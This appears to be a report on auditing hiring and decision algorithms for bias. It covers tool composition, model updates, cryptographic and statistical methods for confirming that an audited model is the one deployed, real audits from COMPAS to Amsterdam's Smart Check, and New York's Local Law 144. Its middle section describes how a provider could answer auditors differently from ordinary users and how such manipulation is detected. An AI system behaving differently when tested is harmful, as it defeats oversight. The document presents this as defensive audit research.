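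Employers often use several tools in sequence. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that algorithms that are fair in isolation do not necessarily form a fair system. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who pass both a CV model and a skills test, and that each tool selects half of the women and half of the men when tested on all applicants. If both tools select the same men but their decisions on women are statistically independent, 50% of men and only 25% of women get an interview. Each tool has an impact ratio of 1, but the combined ratio is 0.5.

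Dwork and Ilvento also showed that seemingly unfair components can form a fair system. For example, suppose the first tool passes 40% of women and 50% of men, and the second then passes 50% of those women and 40% of those men. Overall, 20% of each group would get an interview, so checking either tool alone would be misleading.

An employer that bought the two tools from different companies can detect this by running both on the same applicants, but neither provider can do so without the other's tool. A builder avoids the problem only if it controls the whole process and tests it end to end, including what recruiters do with the recommendations.

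### Updates after the check

A model that passes a fairness check can also be replaced by one with a different bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the gap in selection rates in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of white applicants in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and that the 2026 model showed no significant gap. If an employer had corrected the 2023 model by raising Black applicants' selection rate by 2.12 points, the same correction would have made the 2024 model favour Black applicants by about 2.7 points.

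These models had different names, so a customer could have known that the model had changed. A provider might also update a model without renaming it, and the study did not measure the effect of such updates. New York's Local Law 144 requires a new audit only once a year, and a provider may release several versions in that time.

A deployer that relies on another company's base model may have to switch when that company withdraws the old version, whereas a deployer that controls its whole model can decide when to update it and repeat the fairness check first. A contract with the provider could fix the version or require notice of changes, but the deployer would still need a way to confirm that the provider complied.

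## Methods for confirming that the audited model is the one in use

Even if a contract fixes the model's version, an employer that uses the model through the provider's servers can't see which model is running. Every remote check therefore assumes that the tested model is the deployed one, and that it responds to the auditor as it does to other users. A provider could violate either assumption, deliberately or by accident, and pass a check that its deployed model would fail. A builder can avoid this problem by deploying the same file it tested, as can a buyer that receives the weights and runs them on its own computers.

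The assumption that the audited model is the one in use has already failed in research on live systems. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticized because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. That study was not a fairness check, and it is unclear how often the assumption fails in fairness checks. An auditor is unlikely to detect a failure from the audited decisions alone, since the probes of Goyal, Cen and Ho could not tell real answers from false ones without access to a model's internals. An auditor without that access needs something else to compare the answers with.

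### Private spot checks

The simplest method is to compare decisions made in the audit with decisions made in ordinary use. The auditor first collects the model's decisions on some applicants, for example through an existing customer's account. It then includes the same applicants in the audit, without telling the provider which ones they are, and looks for differences.

If a share p of the audit's answers is not genuine, k independent checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k:

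| Share of answers that are not genuine | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 460 |
| 1% | 39% | 230 |
| 2.5% | 72% | 91 |
| 5% | 92% | 45 |

False answers can change an audit's verdict even when they make up only 0.5% of the total. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit of 400 people, half from each group. Each person counts for half a percentage point of their group's selection rate, so two false answers can move the measured gap by one point, enough to pass a model that is just over the limit. In the running example, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, making a 10-point gap look like 5 would take 50 false answers, or 2.5% of the total. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a large misstatement than a small one.

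The checks also work less well when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 people belong to the smaller group, a single false answer can move the gap by 2.5 points, and 50 checks would catch that answer only 12% of the time. The provider must also be unable to recognise the checks. If it recognised one in five, the 22% in the table would fall to 18%.

A mismatch does not prove that the provider did anything wrong, because language models often choose their words partly at random and the same model can give different decisions on the same CV. An auditor can allow for this by submitting some CVs twice through ordinary use and measuring how often the two decisions differ.

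### Comparing answers with known outcomes

An auditor without any genuine answers may still know what good answers look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues propose a test that uses this knowledge:

1. The auditor collects data on people whose true outcomes it knows, from a source independent of the provider, and keeps the data private.
2. It sets the highest error rate that an honest model could plausibly have. One option is to train several models on the same task and use the error rate of the best one.
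3. It submits the people to the provider's model and measures both the gap between groups and the error rate.
4. It fails the model if the gap is too large, and treats the answers as suspect if the error rate is too high.

The test works because changing answers to close a gap often makes them less accurate. In Case B of the earlier table, for example, equalizing the error rates through post-processing raised errors from 25% to 30% of applicants, which an auditor who expected at most 28% would have noticed.

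Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proved that the test is worthless if the provider knows the auditor's data and threshold, because some set of answers will then always pass both parts. An auditor should therefore not rely on a public dataset. The test also fails if the auditor's own data show no gap in true outcomes. If equal shares of women and men are qualified, making the selection rates more equal can bring the answers closer to the truth, so checking accuracy will not reveal the change.

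In experiments on census records and photographs of celebrities, a provider could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 people. As the audit grew, the gap that could escape detection shrank to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model detected whether a person was smiling. Some gap could still be hidden in the other three, including both models that predicted employment. Smiling is easy to detect, so models from honest providers make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Hiring is probably closer to the harder tasks, and data on true outcomes is scarce there.

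The provider only has to answer queries, and the auditor needs little computing power. But passing the check shows only that the answers are plausibly accurate, and a different model of similar quality could have produced them.

### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues make it harder for a provider to tailor its answers to an audit by hiding which of them the auditor will use. Their method is based on *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in somebody else's database without revealing which entry it is:

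1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of people.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest does not reveal the answers, but the auditor can use it to detect later changes to them.
3. The auditor picks a random part of the candidate set and sends encrypted requests for those answers. The provider's computer processes the requests without decrypting them.
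4. The auditor decrypts the answers, calculates the gap, and compares the spot-check applicants with their genuine answers.

A dishonest provider would now have to falsify answers throughout the candidate set, so the spot checks would have more false answers to find. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap, using candidate sets twice as large as the audit. For race in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the chance that 50 checks would expose the provider rose from 68% to 90%. For sex in a dataset on credit card defaults, it rose from 20% to 36%. In a hate speech dataset with a very small gap and a small minority group, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

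The roughly twofold improvement comes partly from the set-up. Because the provider does not know whom the auditor will pick, it needs a safety margin to be confident of passing. In all seven cases this margin was larger than the permitted gap, so in the calculation the provider hides its whole gap instead of half. With a larger audit, the provider would need a smaller margin, and keeping the audit set secret would add less to the chance of detection.

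The cryptography takes little compute. Retrieving one answer took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. Running the model on the whole candidate set may take more compute, especially if it is a language model. The provider must take part in the protocol but does not have to change the model or its training.

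The result applies only to people like those in the candidate set. In an example from *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025), a model that predicts income in California has a true gap of about 1 percentage point between men and women, but estimates based on people from other states were wrong by about 13 points on average. The paper's solution is for the provider to release a privacy-protected version of its own data, labelled with the model's decisions, but this relies entirely on the provider's honesty.

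### Pooling results from several auditors

A provider has little reason to answer audit queries differently if they are real cases from real customers. One customer may have too few cases, so *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) proposes that organisations such as hospitals or employers pool their results without sharing records such as CVs. In each round, every participant submits some of its own cases to the model and shares only four numbers: how many people it submitted from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions that a single auditor with all the cases would find.

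A participant working for the provider could report invented counts. To limit this risk, each participant checks all new counts against earlier counts from the same source and gives less weight to reports that do not fit. A report three standard deviations from its source's past pattern gets one-sixteenth of the normal weight. Comparing participants with one another would work less well, because an honest hospital with unusual patients would also look suspicious.

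Biswas and colleagues tested this with 20 honest participants and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, auditing a language model that inferred occupations from biographies. All three gaps they examined exceeded the 5-point limit. Without the defence, the audit wrongly passed the model in 97% of runs, and two dishonest participants were always enough to cause this. With the defence, this fell to 3% of runs, and the average error in the estimated gap fell from 15.8 points to 3.4. All the remaining wrong verdicts involved a gap of 6.3 points, only just over the limit. The defence needs very little computing or communication.

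The method protects against dishonest auditors, but it relies on the provider treating audit queries like any others. Using real cases makes this more likely but does not verify it. The method does not need the provider's cooperation, but an employer considering a purchase would have to persuade existing customers to take part. The pooled gap could also differ from the gap among the employer's own applicants, as it did for many positions in the pymetrics data.

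### Certificates that cover use as well as testing

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, connect the tested model to the deployed one directly. They use *zero-knowledge proofs*, with which one party can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Their system has three phases:

1. **Certification.** The provider commits to a model, which fixes it without revealing it, and proves that its gap on a calibration dataset is within the limit.
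2. **Use.** When the model makes a decision for a customer, the customer and the provider exchange signed records. The customer also sends the auditor a short code calculated from the query and the answer. The code does not reveal them, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. **Audit.** The provider proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is within the limit. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's code.

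The third phase is a spot check, in which the auditor can check a very large number of records. To misstate the gap by one percentage point, a provider would have to falsify at least 0.5% of the records in one of the groups. Franzese and colleagues checked 3,800 records per group, so such a provider would have about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. For a misstatement of a quarter of a point, the chance is just under 1%.

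For logistic regression, a simple type of model, certification on a laptop took between 10 seconds and about two and a half minutes, depending on dataset size. Each decision took about 0.23 seconds, and the final audit took about 83 minutes. An earlier system needed about four minutes per decision for a neural network with only 130 parameters. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimated an average of 9.7 seconds of audit time per decision. The language models that Biswas and colleagues tested have more than 160 times as many parameters, so certificates for models of that size could take far longer to produce.

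The guarantee also holds only if the provider, customers and auditor do not collude and customers submit truthful data. The certification phase uses separate thresholds for each group, which carries the same legal risk as other post-processing. Only this first phase is possible before deployment, and by default the provider chooses the calibration data. The employer could instead supply its own past applications and make the later phases a condition of the contract.

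### Rechecking a sample of the provider's work

Interactive proofs reduce the auditor's work by having the provider do most of the evaluation. In the simplest version described in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), the provider first claims a figure, such as a selection rate. The auditor then draws a sample of people, the provider returns a result for each, and the auditor checks that the average matches the claim. Finally, the auditor itself evaluates a small random part of the sample.

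For the auditor to detect a misstatement of size g, the provider makes about 1/g² evaluations and the auditor about 1/g. Ignoring constants, a misstatement of 5 percentage points takes 400 evaluations by the provider and 20 by the auditor. The demographic parity gap requires four figures checked this way, and small groups require more precise figures.

This helps most when each evaluation is expensive, for example because an expert has to judge whether an applicant was qualified. The provider's experts and the auditor's may disagree on some cases. Couteau and colleagues show that the method still works if g is more than twice the average disagreement, so if the experts disagree on 2% of applicants, the auditor can check for misstatements larger than 4 percentage points.

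Couteau and colleagues proved that interacting with the provider does not reduce the number of real applicants an auditor has to find, which remains about 1/g². With computer-generated applicants, the auditor needs only about 1/g, and many auditors can reuse the provider's work, but the result then applies only to the generated population. The paper is purely theoretical and reports no running times. It also assumes that the model stays fixed and that the auditor can evaluate it reliably, so it does not establish that the tested model is the deployed one.

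### What an employer could use now

None of these papers reports a use outside research. Godinot and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept. Franzese and colleagues simulated all the parties on one laptop, and Biswas and colleagues replayed stored answers from openly available models. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe cryptographic methods as more intrusive and technically restrictive, and say they have not yet been adopted.

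An auditor can use spot checks, known outcomes and pooled results with ordinary access to the model. The other methods require the provider's active cooperation. Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose their protocol. A provider might refuse to issue certificates unless a law or a large customer required it, though Couteau and colleagues are more optimistic about voluntary cooperation, because a provider may want a certificate to show to customers. A small employer has no legal power to demand access and little bargaining power.

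But an employer has an advantage over the regulators discussed in most of these papers, because it will eventually be a customer. It can use this advantage only after the model has started screening real applicants, but it then receives the deployed model's decisions and can calculate the gap from them without assuming that the audited model is the one in use. Sampling error can still hide small changes in the model, so the employer can also look for these by resubmitting applications from the original check among the new ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, and the provider does not recognise the old ones, 460 resubmissions have a 90% chance of revealing a change that affects 0.5% of decisions.

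## Audits of real systems, from outside observation to full access

Journalists and researchers have audited several well-known systems already in use, with access ranging from public records to source code. They often had outcome data that a buyer lacks before deployment, so a pre-deployment check with the same access to the system would usually reveal less.

### Public records: COMPAS

The company Northpointe built COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. US courts have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica journalists obtained scores for over 7,000 people whom police in a Florida county, Broward, had arrested during 2013 or 2014. They then looked up who faced new charges within two years. They could not submit cases of their own, so they had even less than black-box access.

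*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the score correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time. The result that drew the most attention was that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk (45% against 23%). ORCAA's *ProPublica report* (2016) put this finding first in its summary.

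Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness. It compared the people whom COMPAS rated as high risk, and found that similar shares of the Black and white defendants among them went on to reoffend. Both sides could be right about their numbers. Suppose a score gives these results for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
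| People rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Share of those rated high risk who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The COMPAS score is fair by Northpointe's measure but unfair by ProPublica's. An imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both measures when groups reoffend at different rates. More access to the system would not have settled which measure matters.

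More access could have settled a second dispute. ProPublica also concluded, from a regression, that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar criminal histories. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that nobody could establish this from the public records. Northpointe calculates the scores from a 137-item questionnaire. Its documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence, but does not give the weights. Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct only 15 of the 40 items behind the subscales, and none of those on work, education or drug use. If young people tend to answer the missing questions differently, a regression that omits those questions will attribute part of the answers' effect to age.

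Rudin and colleagues therefore looked only at the lowest score at each age. According to the documentation, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score, so someone with no criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. These lowest scores should fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead they followed a curve, falling by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33 but only 0.021 points per year after 50.

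ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and COMPAS score. A straight line fitted to the curve that Rudin and colleagues estimated predicts scores that are too low for the youngest defendants. If Black defendants are younger on average, the regression may attribute the difference to race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race. They also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's own measure.

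Their reconstruction is uncertain too. It assumes that, for most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible score on every subscale. They could check this only for the subscales they could reconstruct, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. They also found people with long criminal histories and low scores, but could not tell whether those scores were correct or resulted from errors in data entry or calculation.

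*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) describes ProPublica's findings as not validated, which seems too broad. One of the replies it cites, by Rudin and colleagues, undermines ProPublica's regression but not the difference in error rates, which anyone can calculate from scores and outcomes without knowing the formula. The reason the error rates differed could not be determined from public records. This is a real example of Hardt and colleagues' theoretical result that the same outputs can have more than one explanation.

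The dispute led to a large literature on conflicting definitions of fairness. Several studies had found that simple models based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as complicated ones, so Rudin and colleagues argued that courts did not need a secret formula. A buyer in a similar position could avoid part of the auditing problem by choosing a model simple enough to read.

### Queries on a purpose-built test set: Gender Shades

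In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female, with the same black-box access as any customer. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each portrait by sex and skin type.

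The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies:

| Provider | Error on lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
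| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

A test by skin type alone would have missed much of the problem. Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, a slightly lower rate than for lighter-skinned men.

Black-box access was enough to measure these gaps because the auditors could label the photographs themselves. Auditors of a CV-screening model would find it much harder to label applicants as qualified or unqualified. The auditors could not tell from their queries why the errors occurred. Unrepresentative training data is a plausible cause, but they had no access to that data.

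All three companies in the first audit released improved versions within months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the earlier publicity, still had error rates about as high as the other three had originally. This suggests that the audit prompted the improvements, although the companies could have differed in other ways. There is weaker evidence that the software improved for darker-skinned women in general, because the follow-up used the same photographs and the providers may have fixed little beyond those test cases.

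### Scores, inputs and outcomes: a health-risk model

US hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. They had access to the scores, the data used to produce them, the quantity the model predicts, and patients' later health and costs. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

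The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The researchers traced this to the choice of target. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much their care would cost. In the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch between illness and cost to unequal access to care, which means less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

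An auditor who tested the model against costs, the target it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong, because patients with the same score had similar costs regardless of race. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. If a CV model is trained to predict managers' ratings, an audit against those ratings could miss bias in the same way.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions. Ideally, a hospital would select the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and neither costs nor the number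 of conditions measures that directly.

The provider confirmed the bias on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a correction. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. The hospital could not have retrained the model by itself.

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that researchers without a model's training data, objective and method can only guess at the causes of a disparity. But their own analysis did not need the model's weights. The most useful inside information was what the model had been trained to predict, which a provider could disclose in one sentence. A hospital that knew this could have repeated most of the analysis with its own records. Those records cover patients with low scores as well as high ones, whereas an employer has no such records for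 the applicants it rejects.

### Source code by agreement: pymetrics

In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics, the hiring company whose records Bommasani and colleagues later studied. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a cooperative audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, unlike audits such as *Gender Shades*, in which the companies did not know about the test. Pymetrics gave the team its source code, internal documents and the working files from seven client projects, one of which included complete training and test data. The team also watched a data scientist train and deploy a model.

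The auditors agreed in advance not to question the company's use of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not assess whether the games predict job performance. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university before it saw the findings, so that payment could not depend on a good result. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they did not alter the methods or results.

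The audit asked whether the company's process did what the company claimed:

- **Calculation:** The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- **Use of protected attributes:** The models did not train on race or sex. The company used these only to test finished models.
- **Manipulation:** The auditors fed the system distorted data about a client's employees, but could not produce a biased model that passed the test.
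- **Human error:** Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from deploying an untested model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
- **Missing data:** When players skipped part of a game, the company filled the gap with the median value. Some groups had more gaps than others, but the model still passed when the auditors used more accurate methods to fill them.

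Black-box queries could not have revealed most of this, particularly the missing safeguard in the software. Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics passed, within the limits of the audit.

The auditors could not directly check whether pymetrics's test group resembled real applicants. The group typically contained more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, and the company used the same kind of group for jobs that might attract quite different people. The company's data on its players' countries and occupations were only partly reassuring. The auditors noted that pymetrics retested its models on real applicants after deployment, but the audit did not cover that process.

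Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact at some positions, which shows why this gap matters. Their finding is consistent with the audit, since the applicants for those jobs may have differed from the test group, but an employer that read only the audit could have been too confident.

### Retraining by an independent monitor: Upstart

The investigation of Upstart, the lender Black and colleagues described, went further because the auditors could retrain the model. It began after the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last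 of Relman Colfax's four public reports on the investigation.

Even with this access, the monitor did not know applicants' race. According to Relman Colfax's second report (2021), it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the error-prone method of inferring race from surnames and neighbourhoods. The monitor investigated impact ratios below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black applicants fell below this threshold, but the public reports do not give the exact figure. The monitor found no evidence that any individual input was a close substitute for race, but its method could not rule out that the model combined inputs into one.

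The monitor then searched for a less discriminatory alternative. Under US fair lending law, a lender may have to replace a model that disadvantages a protected group if another model would serve its legitimate business needs with less disparity. The monitor removed different combinations of inputs, adjusted the training settings and retrained the model many times. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) discusses two of the results in detail:

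| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Number of loans accepted | 3.7% higher | 10.5% higher |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The error points come from a confidential measure that combines the risks of default and early repayment. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan correctly, which the monitor knew was false. Model 2 was essentially as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

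The monitor considered Model 2 acceptable and Model 4 too inaccurate. It based this on its estimate that the existing model's average error would vary by chance by about 10 points in either direction from one test to another. The monitor argued that if Upstart was willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, it could hardly call an alternative within the same range unacceptable.

Upstart preferred to compare the two models on the same data. Suppose the existing model has an error of 1,000 on one set of loans and 1,030 on another, while the alternative has errors of 1,005 and 1,035. The alternative is worse by 5 points both times, so with enough such comparisons Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate. The monitor would reply that this difference is small compared with the 30-point variation between sets.

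Upstart's method is better for detecting whether one model is less accurate, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's method measures that only roughly, because its range depends on the number of test subsets, which has no bearing on how much accuracy a lender needs. Using 15 subsets instead of 5 would have narrowed the range from 10 points to about 5, though Model 2 would have passed either way.

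The monitor also tested whether differences in accuracy persist over time. It built simpler versions of an existing model and an alternative from loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's view that small differences may not last. But the monitor had used later data to choose the alternative's inputs, which may have affected the result.

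Relman Colfax reported in 2024 that Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 limit and a test before every model update. The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for fairness. The monitor warned that a lender that requires a fairer model to match its current model's accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt one, but conceded that a court might side with Upstart. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reported that Upstart described the disparity as an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity.

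Even with full access, nobody knew how many rejected applicants would have repaid, because the training data contained only people to whom Upstart had already lent money. Confidentiality measures also made the work much slower than an internal test. An ordinary buyer probably could not afford such an investigation.

### Control over data and training: Amsterdam

Amsterdam's city government developed its own model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for closer investigation by city staff, so it did not have to ask a provider for anything. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application. The city listed equal treatment among the model's advantages and cited its own analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

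*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) covered the project for MIT Technology Review, as part of a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city had followed recommended practices for responsible AI and invested heavily in time and money. According to the Pulitzer Center, it responded to a public records request by giving the reporters several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants. Private providers rarely give reporters this much access to their systems.

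The first version was biased in testing. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post from The Digital Speaker, reports that the model unfairly targeted migrants and men, even though its inputs did not include sensitive characteristics. The city reweighted the training examples to correct this. It then tried the revised model on live applications and again found biases, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective enough and ended the project.

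It is unclear why the correction did not hold. The new applicants may have differed from those in the historical data, a form of distribution shift. The historical data may also have reflected which applicants staff chose to investigate, and changing the weights would not add the cases staff had missed. A correction for bias against men could also have gone too far.

The Amsterdam case is good evidence that control over training does not guarantee a fair model. It is weaker evidence on whether training from scratch is easier than checking a bought model, because nobody attempted the same task with a bought model. A buyer could have run the same pilot and found the same bias, but it could not have reweighted the training data and tried again after the first bad result, as the city did. Even with that control, the city had no reliable way to know before the pilot whether the fix would work.

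### Access and conclusions

| System | Access | What the auditors could conclude | What remained uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Public scores and later charges | Error rates differed by race | Whether race affected the score, and which measure of fairness to use |
| Face analysis | Queries with labelled photographs | Error rates differed by sex and skin type, and later versions did better | The cause, and how far the improvement extended beyond the test set |
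| Health-risk score | Scores, inputs, target and outcomes | Predicting cost instead of health caused the bias | How best to measure who needs help |
| pymetrics | Code, documents and sample data | The company tested its models as it claimed | Whether models would pass among the applicants for each job |
| Upstart | Data and the ability to retrain | A less discriminatory model was possible | How much accuracy the lender should give up |
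| Smart Check | Full control by the city | The corrected model was still biased in live use | Why the correction failed |

The auditors in these cases had different questions as well as different levels of access. The auditors of pymetrics had far more access than those of the face-analysis software, but they checked whether the company followed its own procedure. The table cannot show what they would have found if they had asked a different question.

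The cases are also not a random sample. Journalists and researchers tend to investigate systems they already suspect, and an audit that finds serious bias attracts more attention than one that finds none. Companies that volunteer for an audit may be unusually confident of passing. Relman Colfax suspected that many other companies would have refused to share what Upstart shared. These audits therefore cannot show how often third-party models are unfair, or whether they are unfair more often than models that organisations train themselves.

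## Surveys and compliance studies: hiring in New York and hospitals in the United States

Investigations of well-known systems show what a fairness check can find, but not how many deployers run one. Some evidence on this comes from New York City, which has enforced a bias audit requirement for hiring tools since 2023, and from a national survey of US hospitals, many of which get predictive models from their medical records software vendor.

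### What Local Law 144 requires

New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

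The law covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In the running example, the law applies if the employer interviews exactly the applicants the CV model recommends, but not if the employer gives the same model's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight.

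For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven race and ethnicity categories, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. The auditor also reports how many people had an unknown sex or race. In the running example, the impact ratio for women would be 0.75. The employer could publish that ratio and keep using the model, because the law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a plaintiff could cite the published ratio.

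If the tool produces scores instead of recommendations, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. That cutoff may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose half of 1,000 women and half of 1,000 men score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and these are 70 women and 130 men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.54.

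The groups for combinations of race and sex can be very small. If the employer's 2,000 past applications were spread evenly over 14 combinations, each group would have about 143 people, well short of the 390 needed to detect a 10-point gap reliably. In the city's own worked example, also for a CV screener, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, the only one below 0.8. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules allow an auditor to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the auditor could have omitted this one.

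### When an employer can use pooled or test data

The rules distinguish *historical data*, which come from using the tool on real applicants or employees, from *test data*, which means any other data. An audit normally has to use historical data, but there are exceptions:

| Employer's situation | May it rely on other employers' historical data? | May it rely on test data? |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Yes | Yes |
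| Has used the tool but has too little data for a statistically significant audit | Yes, if it contributes its own data | Yes |
| Has used the tool and has enough data | Yes, if it contributes its own data | No |

The city has not defined "statistically significant" here and leaves the judgement to the auditor.

The employer in the running example has never used the CV model, so it can use either test data or an audit of the provider's other clients. Its 2,000 past applications count as test data because the model did not screen them when they arrived. In the city's worked example of an audit of other clients, the vendor supplies pooled records in which the tool selected 48% of men and 47% of women, for a ratio of 0.98. If the employer posted this audit, it would comply with the law without running the test that gives 0.75 for its own applicants. The other clients do not need to have hired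 for the same kind of job.

After a year of use, the employer would have to contribute its own data to a pooled audit, but this might change the result very little. Suppose it has selected 30% of 1,000 women and 40% of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.75, while the other clients have selected 47% of 9,000 women and 48% of 9,000 men. The pooled rates are 45.3% and 47.2%, so the published ratio is 0.96. The pooled ratio for pymetrics similarly hid adverse impact at some positions.

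The law therefore requires a check before deployment, but the check need not cover the employer's own applicants. Only the employer has this duty. Under the city's guidance, a vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool but is not responsible for one.

### How few audits employers published

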